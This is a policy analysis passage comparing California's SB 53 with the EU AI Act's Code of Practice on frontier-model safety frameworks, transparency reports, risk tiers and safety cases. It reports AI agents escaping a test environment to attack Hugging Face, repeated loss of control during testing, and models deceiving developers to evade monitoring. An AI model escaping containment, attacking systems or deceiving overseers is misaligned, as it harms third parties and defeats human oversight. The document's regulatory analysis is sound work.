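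The definition in SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so a company has to decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material". The sketch by Buhl and colleagues gave numbers for both the size and the probability.

### The ten topics of a framework

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten topics. The sentences on the right are invented examples of what the developer might write.

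| Topic | A sentence the company might write |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and industry best practice | "We use the NIST profile for generative AI." |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "Our biology tier begins where novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices without it." |
| 3. Mitigations based on the assessments | "Models in the tier refuse dangerous biology questions, and we monitor attempts to get around the refusals." |
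| 4. Review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | "A safety committee meets before each release." |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | "We invite outside experts to test our models where appropriate." |
| 6. Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | "We treat a model as new if further training raises its score on any of our risk tests by a tenth." |
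| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | "Two employees must approve every copy of the weights." |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | "A duty officer looks into every alert within a day." |
| 9. Internal governance | "The head of safety reports to the board each quarter." |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | "We log everything our models do when they write our code." |

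The law does not prescribe the content of any row. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before it passed, says developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company that never uses outside testers could probably satisfy topic 5 by saying so. Topic 1 links the law only loosely to documents such as the NIST framework, since a company must describe its approach to standards but need not follow any particular one.

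This restraint responds to a dilemma that Ziosi (2026) describes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. Legislators who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but if they wait, serious risks may go unaddressed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify what they can. Ziosi lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of California's choices in putting the law into effect.

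### The two halves of a transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties. The first half of the report requires no knowledge of the model's dangers. In it, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on the model's use.

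Only large developers must write the second half. It summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company made under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to fulfil the framework. Both halves may appear in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers publish with a model. For the biology trial, the second half could be this short:

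```
Assessment       We gave a biology task to 250 novices with the model
                 and 250 without it.

Results          30% succeeded with the model and 20% without it.
                 The ratio, 1.5, is below our risk tier, which begins at 2.

Third parties    No outside evaluators took part.

Other steps      Our safety committee met before the release.
```

That would probably be enough. The law does not require the company to report the interval around the ratio or to justify its test and threshold. If users find better ways to prompt the model and the ratio rises to 2.0 within a year, the company does not have to issue a new report, because it has not modified the model. It would have to test again only if it had promised to in its framework.

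### Where the law requires reasons

Sorted into the four kinds of duty, the main clauses look like this:

| Duty | What the developer must do under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Task duty | write, implement and comply with a framework; review it at least once a year; keep unredacted documents for five years; run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns |
| Disclosure duty | publish the framework and the transparency reports; send the state summaries on internal use; report critical safety incidents |
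| Justification duty | give reasons for material changes to the framework and for redactions |
| Acceptance duty | none |

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, it could relax a rule and release a model under the new rule before publishing the change or its justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it.

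The law does not similarly require a company to justify its original framework. A company that raised a tier's ratio from 2 to 3 would have to publish its reasons, but one that set the ratio at 10 from the start would never have to defend that number. This gives cautious legal departments some reason to start with lenient tiers, since tightening them later is easy to explain.

The other justification duty applies to redactions. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. This is useful for understanding why a passage is missing, but the reasons are unrelated to whether the model is safe.

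No clause of the law requires a company to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Topic 4 comes closest, because the framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to deploy. That description could be "A safety committee meets before each release", which doesn't require the committee to reach a conclusion. Signatories of the EU Code do have to conclude that the risk is acceptable, but a Californian developer has that duty only if it writes it into its own framework.

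### How a company's own words bind it

A framework becomes enforceable because the law lists failure to comply with it among the violations that carry a penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog on AI companies, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that companies may choose whatever rules they like but must then follow them. How much a rule binds therefore depends on how the company phrased it. Suppose the company releases its model without the safeguards for its biology tier:

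| Rule in the framework | Does the release breach it? |
|---|---|
| "A model is in the tier if its estimated ratio is 2 or more." | No. The estimate is 1.5. |
| "A model is in the tier if the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 2 or more." | Yes. The upper end is 2.05. |
| "A model is in the tier if the upper 95% limit is 2 or more." | That depends on the calculation. The two-sided interval ends at 2.05, but the one-sided limit is 1.95. |
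| "We take trial results into account when we decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards." | Hardly. The company only has to show that it considered the trial. |

The second rule in the table is the most informative, and it is the only one that clearly exposes the company to a penalty. A company that writes vaguely loses some credibility with readers but gains a good deal of legal safety. The attorney general could argue that a framework as loosely worded as the last row does not describe an approach to thresholds at all, and that the company has therefore failed to publish a compliant document. That argument might work against an empty framework, but it would be much harder to make against 30 pages of general statements written in good faith.

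A company can also replace its second-row rule with the first-row rule. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it could do this with management's approval, but under SB 53 it must tell the public and give a reason. "The point estimate is our best single measure of the model's effect" would be true and probably an adequate justification. The public could at least see if the company changed its rule in the same month that a model failed the old one.

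### The ban on misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. An exception protects statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief without grounds is no defence. The Assembly committee lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

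The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk usefully pushes a company to check its reasoning before announcing that its model poses no such risk. The company needs grounds that a court would find reasonable, and the surest way to have them is to write down the argument beforehand, along with the objections it considered. This written argument, or safety case, would help even if the company never published it.

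An accurate report may still violate the law, because the ban also covers misleading statements. Every number in the sample report above is correct, but the attorney general could argue that readers will take "below our risk tier" as a settled finding, even though the interval extends past 2. The company would answer that the law calls for a summary and that it reported its best estimate. The company probably has the stronger argument. Its case would be weaker if it had written that the trial proved the model was outside the tier, because the trial didn't prove that.

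But a company can also avoid the problem by claiming less. The law never requires it to assert that a model is safe, so it can publish only its results, with a few qualifications. A full safety argument contains many more statements that might turn out to be wrong than a table of results does, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the table. Companies will probably give fewer sweeping assurances and more narrow, hedged ones, which is an improvement on advertising but does not produce safety cases. This prediction is based on companies' incentives, and no court appears to have interpreted the clause yet.

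The good-faith exception also protects a company only from the penalty under SB 53. The law leaves existing remedies in place, and under California's Unfair Competition Law the attorney general can sue over business statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. A company that says nothing about safety avoids liability under both laws.

### Internal use, incidents and penalties

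Developers use their own models for research and programming long before they sell them, and SB 53 requires no transparency report at that stage. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 gives the office no power to reject a summary or demand the underlying assessment.

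Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
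- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Only the last item covers near misses. A developer that files a report must explain why the event qualifies, but a developer that decides an event does not qualify need not explain that decision to anyone.

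A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that never published its transparency report would be breaking the law but would not face this penalty.

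The attorney general must also learn that something went wrong, which is difficult when the evidence consists of summaries. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In the example, such an employee might be the only person outside management who knew that the team had calculated both 1.95 and 2.05 before choosing which limit to use.

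### Two disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

Several developers had frameworks before SB 53, as the Legislature acknowledged in its findings. In December 2025, Anthropic published one written for the new law. The best-documented disputes since then concern OpenAI.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as High, and the Midas Project read the framework as promising, at that level, protections against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only where high cyber capability was combined with an ability to work autonomously over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Because OpenAI was interpreting its own framework, it could easily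 choose a reading that suited it. That reading may be right, but clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

The second dispute, which leaves less room for interpretation, concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements. According to Forlini, the company committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the system cards contained no risk tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations in 2026.

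OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability, that framework's highest level. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That defence might cover the categories the two documents share, but according to the Midas Project, the older one has no assessment for loss of control.

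If the description of the framework is right, OpenAI either assigned the tiers and left these assessment results out of its transparency reports, or never assigned them and so did not comply with its framework. The financial risk is small in either case. The maximum penalty would be $3 million at one violation per release, or $12 million if a court counted each of the four categories separately.

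### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

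This looks like the kind of event a frontier safety law is for, but the state's position was that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definitions, only the item on deception could apply, because no death or injury was reported and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. A model that breaks out through a security flaw has not obviously deceived its developer. Late amendments had limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In August, OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

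Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also states that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it attributes to the company. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

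These allegations closely resemble the conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but they rely on older laws. Those laws allow the state to ask a court to stop dangerous testing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They also cover conduct that no framework mentions. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another statute can violate the Unfair Competition Law. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 itself.

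The case also tests the "verify" half of the law's design. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, even an attorney general with formal investigative powers has struggled to see the evidence behind a developer's safety statements, and the Office of Emergency Services has much weaker powers.

### What California gave up with SB 1047

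Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them.

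SB 1047 also came close to an acceptance duty. A developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. If the company in the example had spent enough on training to fall under the bill, it would have had to decide whether an interval up to 2.05 was compatible with that rule. Independent auditors would have checked its compliance each year, and the attorney general could have gone to court over an imminent threat to public safety.

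The bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The new law kept the size threshold he had criticised but dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

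The Legislature weakened SB 53 further before passing it. The Assembly committee records that amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Due care remains in the act only as a legislative finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and the finding carries no penalty.

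## How the EU Code makes companies justify a release

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, which California's law does not require. It also commits to explaining its conclusion in writing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

### A binding duty and a voluntary code

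Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. Systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Article 55 duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

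The article does not explain what makes an assessment adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the act "relatively vague" on this point in July 2025. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published that month. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments divided into numbered measures.

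On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the act's requirements, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. A company may therefore rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's statement of objectives. Article 55 presumes conformity only for companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Companies may rely on a code only until such a standard is published. CSET is therefore too generous when it describes signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity".

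The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not listed, nor were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter matters only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, so it has little practical effect on many smaller signatories.

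A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the act's obligations, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they would then have to show compliance as any other non-signatory does.

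The gap analysis matters because the Code is more demanding than the article it implements. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't explicitly make release conditional on the remaining risk being acceptable. A company outside the Code could argue that it fulfilled its duty by assessing the risk and reducing it somewhat. The Commission could reply that a duty to mitigate makes little sense without some idea of how much mitigation is enough. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, has said that many of the act's most consequential provisions on such models allow more than one reasonable interpretation, and the duty to mitigate looks like one of them.

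### From a scenario to an estimate

The Code's argument begins with ways a model could cause harm. CSET lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model may pose. For each risk they find, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the company. The company in the example could write a scenario in which a person with no training in biology uses the model to make a pathogen and releases it in a crowded place.

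Under Measure 3.3, the company then models the risk by working out how the scenario could unfold and what would have to go wrong at each step. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Neither the NIST framework nor California's law requires a company to connect a laboratory result with real-world harm in this way. A very simple model for the biology example might look like the one below. All its numbers except the two success rates are invented, and it assumes that the trial's results carry over to real attempts.

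```
People who try in a year                              20
Success on the laboratory task without the model      20%
Success on the laboratory task with the model         30%
Chance of completing every other step undetected      1 in 10,000

Expected attacks a year without the model
    20 × 0.20 × 0.0001  =  0.0004

Expected attacks a year with the model
    20 × 0.30 × 0.0001  =  0.0006

Added by the model      =  0.0002, or one attack in 5,000 years
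```

If each attack killed at least 1,000 people, a rate of one attack in 5,000 years would be 2,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which was one in ten million per year. With 20 attempts a year, the risk would fall below that limit only if the chance of completing every other step were less than one in 20 million.

The calculation also shows which numbers matter most. If the true ratio were 2.05, the top of the trial's interval, the model would add 0.00042 attacks a year, about twice the original estimate. If the chance of completing the other steps were 1 in 1,000, the model would add ten times the original estimate, and the company has no trial data to show whether that chance or the original one is right. A careful company would put as much effort into estimating this chance as into recruiting novices.

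The Code does not require such figures. An estimate under Measure 3.4 may be qualitative, and Samwald and colleagues give "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example. A company that gives only such an estimate has done little more than pick a cell in a matrix like the one in MIL-STD-882E. This may be more honest than multiplying guesses, but it makes the company's assumptions harder to challenge. The Code does require estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so a vague label will become harder to defend if other companies start to publish good quantitative models.

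### Risk tiers and the reasons for them

The company next needs a rule for deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, it must put that rule in its framework and justify it. Under Measure 4.1, it must define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what the model can do, and it may add other metrics such as the model's tendencies or the risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must assess.

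The company must also "justify how the use of these tiers" ensures that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. Unlike the justification duty in California's law, this one applies to the original tiers as well as to later changes.

Suppose a company decides that its biology tier begins where novices with the model succeed ten times as often as novices without it. The model in the example has not reached that tier, and no model could, because 20% of the novices succeed unaided, which limits the ratio on this task to 5. The tier is still measurable and meets every formal requirement in Measure 4.1. The flaw becomes apparent only when someone has to explain why the tier keeps the risk acceptable.

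The company with a tier at 2 also has a difficult explanation to write. It could use its risk model to show how much harm a doubling would add. It could also argue that the safeguards it applies from that point on would prevent most of the added harm. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must at least outline these safeguards for each tier, since reaching a tier does not by itself make a model unacceptable. For each risk with tiers, the framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, along with the assumptions behind that estimate.

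CSET considers it critical that companies define their tiers in advance, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. The Code is less strict. A company must confirm its framework (obtain any internal approvals its own rules require) at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, but it may update the framework later. If it does, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. A company could therefore raise its tier from 2 to 3 after a trial with unfavourable results, but having to leave a dated explanation in the regulator's files is a real deterrent.

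Some companies may find it hard to know what the Code expects of them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning requirements such as measurable tiers into effective risk management. The evaluation group METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code, but cautioned that the example might not fully adhere to it.

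### The safety margin

A company may not simply compare its test result with the tier. Under Measure 4.1, it must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty about | Example in the Code | In the biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| the sources of risk | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment. | Better prompting and scaffolding could raise the ratio by a third within a year. |
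| the assessment | Testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. | A trial with 500 novices leaves an interval from 1.10 to 2.05, and skilled users may get more help than novices did. |
| the safeguards | Users circumvent or disable them. | The model refused some questions during the trial, and users may find ways around the refusals. |

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code does not set its size or specify how to combine the three kinds of uncertainty. A company that assumes the worst case for all three at once will rarely find a capable model acceptable, while one that treats them as independent, and so unlikely to reach their worst cases together, can defend a much smaller margin. Either choice may be reasonable, but the company has to make one and report it.

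### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, signatories must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary. They must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before they proceed.

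The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, which partly addresses Feakins, Habli and Morgan's complaint about safety cases for finished models. Companies must run lighter evaluations throughout development, at trigger points they choose and justify, such as a given amount of training compute. They may leave the full assessment until just before they place the model on the market, when they have already made the expensive decisions about training.

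In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argues that this structure makes the Code harder to game. The detailed measures all serve a higher commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a company gains less by satisfying one of them in a way that defeats its purpose. The tier at a ratio of 10, for example, passes the detailed tests of measurability but fails the higher commitment. The Code supports this reading, since it states that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. However, this protection works only if a reader notices the failure and can insist on a correction.

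### Reasons in the Model Report

The framework sets out the general rule, and the Model Report applies it to one model. Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", requires the report to give a "detailed justification" of the company's conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to describe the safety margins the company used.

The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is unusual among the instruments considered here. For the company in the example, one such condition could be that users discover a prompting technique that makes novices much more successful. Naming these conditions in advance gives the AI Office and the company's own staff something definite to watch for. The company will also find it harder to dismiss a bad result if it has already written that such a result would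 undo its argument.

Finally, Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe how it decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company had a say and whether and how independent evaluators' findings influenced the decision. This is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, since a manager can accept the remaining risk under that standard with a signature. However, a company that consulted nobody could still comply with Measure 7.2 by reporting that fact.

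### When the company must reopen the report

Under Measure 7.6, a company has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
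- People use the model differently or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the company's evaluations or reveal much better ways to evaluate.

For an update, the company must repeat the full assessment, including the decision on whether the risk is acceptable. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish this work before it releases the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to a model that the company has already assessed.

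If users find better prompts for an unmodified model, a signatory of the Code would have to reopen its safety argument, whereas California's law requires no new report.

Incidents can have the same effect. The experimental OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face were not on the market, but the Code also counts incidents that involve "a similar model". The attack could therefore undermine the justification for an OpenAI model that is on the market, if that model resembles the experimental ones in the relevant respects. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent incidents.

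The trigger is weak because the company decides whether it has reasonable grounds, and a company that does not look for problems will find fewer of them. The Code counters this by requiring companies to monitor the model after release and to give some independent evaluators free access to it, so that people outside the company can also find problems.

### How a Model Report compares with a safety case

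The Code requires material for every part of a safety case:

| Part of a safety case | Where the Code requires it | What a company may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Measures 7.1 and 7.3: the model's versions, its expected uses, and assumptions about how others will build it into their systems | little of importance |
| Claim | Measure 7.2: the systemic risks are acceptable | a level of risk that someone else has set |
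| Argument | Measure 4.1: why the tiers keep risk acceptable; Measure 7.2: why this model's risks are acceptable | an explicit link from each piece of evidence to the conclusion |
| Evidence | Measure 7.3: the relevant test results and how the company obtained them | results that it judges irrelevant |
| Defeaters | Measure 4.1: uncertainties in the margin; Measure 7.2: conditions that would undo the justification; Measure 7.3: limits of the safeguards | objections that it considered and dismissed |

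The Code handles defeaters better than the other instruments do, but incompletely. Measure 7.2 covers conditions that might arise later, whereas many defeaters are doubts about the existing evidence, such as the suspicion that novices used the model clumsily. The safety margin has to cover these doubts, but a company can combine several of them into one number without recording how it weighed each. *Assurance 2.0* also recommends a countercase, which is the full argument against the claim, but no measure in the Code requires one.

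The Code prescribes the topics of a Model Report but not the form of its argument. A company could present its justification as a diagram that links every claim to numbered evidence, or as eight pages of prose that leave the reader to guess which test supports which sentence. Both might count as "detailed". Defence Standard 00-056 does not prescribe a notation either, but it requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, which gives a reviewer grounds to send back a confusing one. The AI Office would have to find similar grounds in the word "detailed" or in the Code's general demand for appropriate methods. The lack of a set structure is probably the easiest difference to fix, since the AI Office could publish a template without changing the substance of anyone's duties.

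The Code does not define "acceptable" risk. CSET notes that providers determine the level themselves and that people may differ in how much risk they tolerate. One signatory could therefore accept a risk that another would refuse, and each could write a sound argument based on its own tolerance. Signatories still have somewhat less freedom than organisations using the NIST framework, because they must explain their criteria to a regulator and the criteria must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But the AI Office has no numerical threshold for judging whether a company's estimate of, for example, one attack in 5,000 years is acceptable.

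Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these positions as decisions. This understates the Code on the meaning of "safe", because Measure 4.1 requires a company to state and justify its acceptance criteria. A company must also keep a record of its key decisions in case the AI Office requests it. Her criticism is stronger on when to stop testing. Measure 7.2 does not require the company to explain why it ended its trial at 500 novices, although 100 more would have brought the upper end of the interval just below the tier. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies should decide.

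Under the EU Code, a company does not need official approval to release a model. Measure 7.7 requires the company to submit its Model Report only "by the time" it places the model on the market, so it can do both on the same day. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) instead describes the report as due before release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for the release but need not include the test results behind it. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives those results.

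The AI Office can see the framework somewhat earlier. If a company confirms its first framework two weeks before release and takes the full five business days to send it, the office still has about a week to review the tiers. It could object to a tier that no model can reach, but it would not yet know how the new model performed. The office can also intervene after release, with powers that include requests for documents and corrective measures. Under the military standards, by contrast, someone other than the contractor must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

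A conscientious company's Model Report would effectively be a safety case. The Code does not guarantee this, because each company decides how rigorously to argue and how much risk to accept. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a report meets this standard, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET regrets this limit because it reduces public scrutiny.

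### The interval in the worked example

Under the NIST framework or California's law, the company in the example could write only that its ratio of 1.5 is less than 2, even though the interval extends to 2.05.

Under the Code, that sentence would not be enough. Measure 4.1 requires a margin for uncertainty in the assessment, and the interval measures that uncertainty. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include details of the margin. If the company left the interval out, it could not claim to have made the determination that Measure 4.2 requires, and would have no basis for going ahead.

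The company could try to argue that the model is still below the tier. It might use the one-sided limit, 1.95, and explain that it worries only about underestimating the danger. The AI Office might accept that. But the margin must also allow for improvements after the assessment, and the company expects better prompting and scaffolding to raise the ratio by a third within a year:

| | At release | After a year of gains |
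|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| One-sided 95% limit | 1.95 | 2.60 |
| Upper end of the two-sided interval | 2.05 | 2.73 |

Every figure in the last column falls within the tier. A larger trial would not help, because it would narrow the interval around the estimate of 1.5 but not lower the estimate, and adding a third to 1.5 gives 2.

The company could instead promise to repeat the assessment after six months. The margin would then have to cover only half a year of gains, which at a steady rate would take the best estimate to 1.73. To keep the upper end of the two-sided interval below 2 as well, the company would need about 1,200 novices in each group, nearly five times as many as it had. A trial that large would be slow and expensive, but it would be a legitimate way to justify the release.

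The cheaper course is to treat the model as if it had already reached the tier. The company's framework then needs another tier above it, since Measure 4.1 requires at least one that the model has not reached. The core of the justification might read:

```
Claim        The biological risk from releasing this model is acceptable.

We treat the model as being in the tier that begins at a ratio of 2 because the trial's interval (1.10 to 2.05) extends into that tier, and we expect better prompting to raise the ratio by a third in a year.

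             We have put the safeguards for the tier in place. Specialists
             whom we hired to get around them succeeded in 4 of 1,000 attempts.

No longer    - A new technique gets around the safeguards in more than
holds if       1 of 100 attempts.
             - The ratio without safeguards reaches 4, where our next
               tier begins.
```

This document is much better than the four-line summary that would probably satisfy California's law. It openly addresses the part of the interval above 2 and commits the company to conditions that others can check. It also moves the dispute from the novices to the safeguards. Even at a success rate of 4 in 1,000, somebody who can make 250 attempts can expect one to work, so the company would still have to explain why its monitoring would catch that person first.

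## Fixed requirements and permitted alternatives in the EU Code

A signatory of the EU Code argues for its release in its own way, but the same chapter also contains rules on how to encrypt a model's weights, how many samples of test output to hand over and how soon to report an accident. Most of these rules leave some room for argument. Samwald and colleagues combine the fixed part and the argued part in four ways, for which the Code has no names of its own:

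| Method | Fixed part | What the company may argue |
|---|---|---|
| Default with an alternative | the security controls in Appendix 4 | that a different control meets the same objective |
| Presumption of compliance | a listed allocation of responsibilities in Measure 8.1 | that a different allocation also satisfies the measure |
| Exemption by comparison | the tests in Appendix 2 | that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one |
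| Minimum evidence | test results, samples and outside evaluators | what the evidence shows about the risk |

### Security controls and their substitutes

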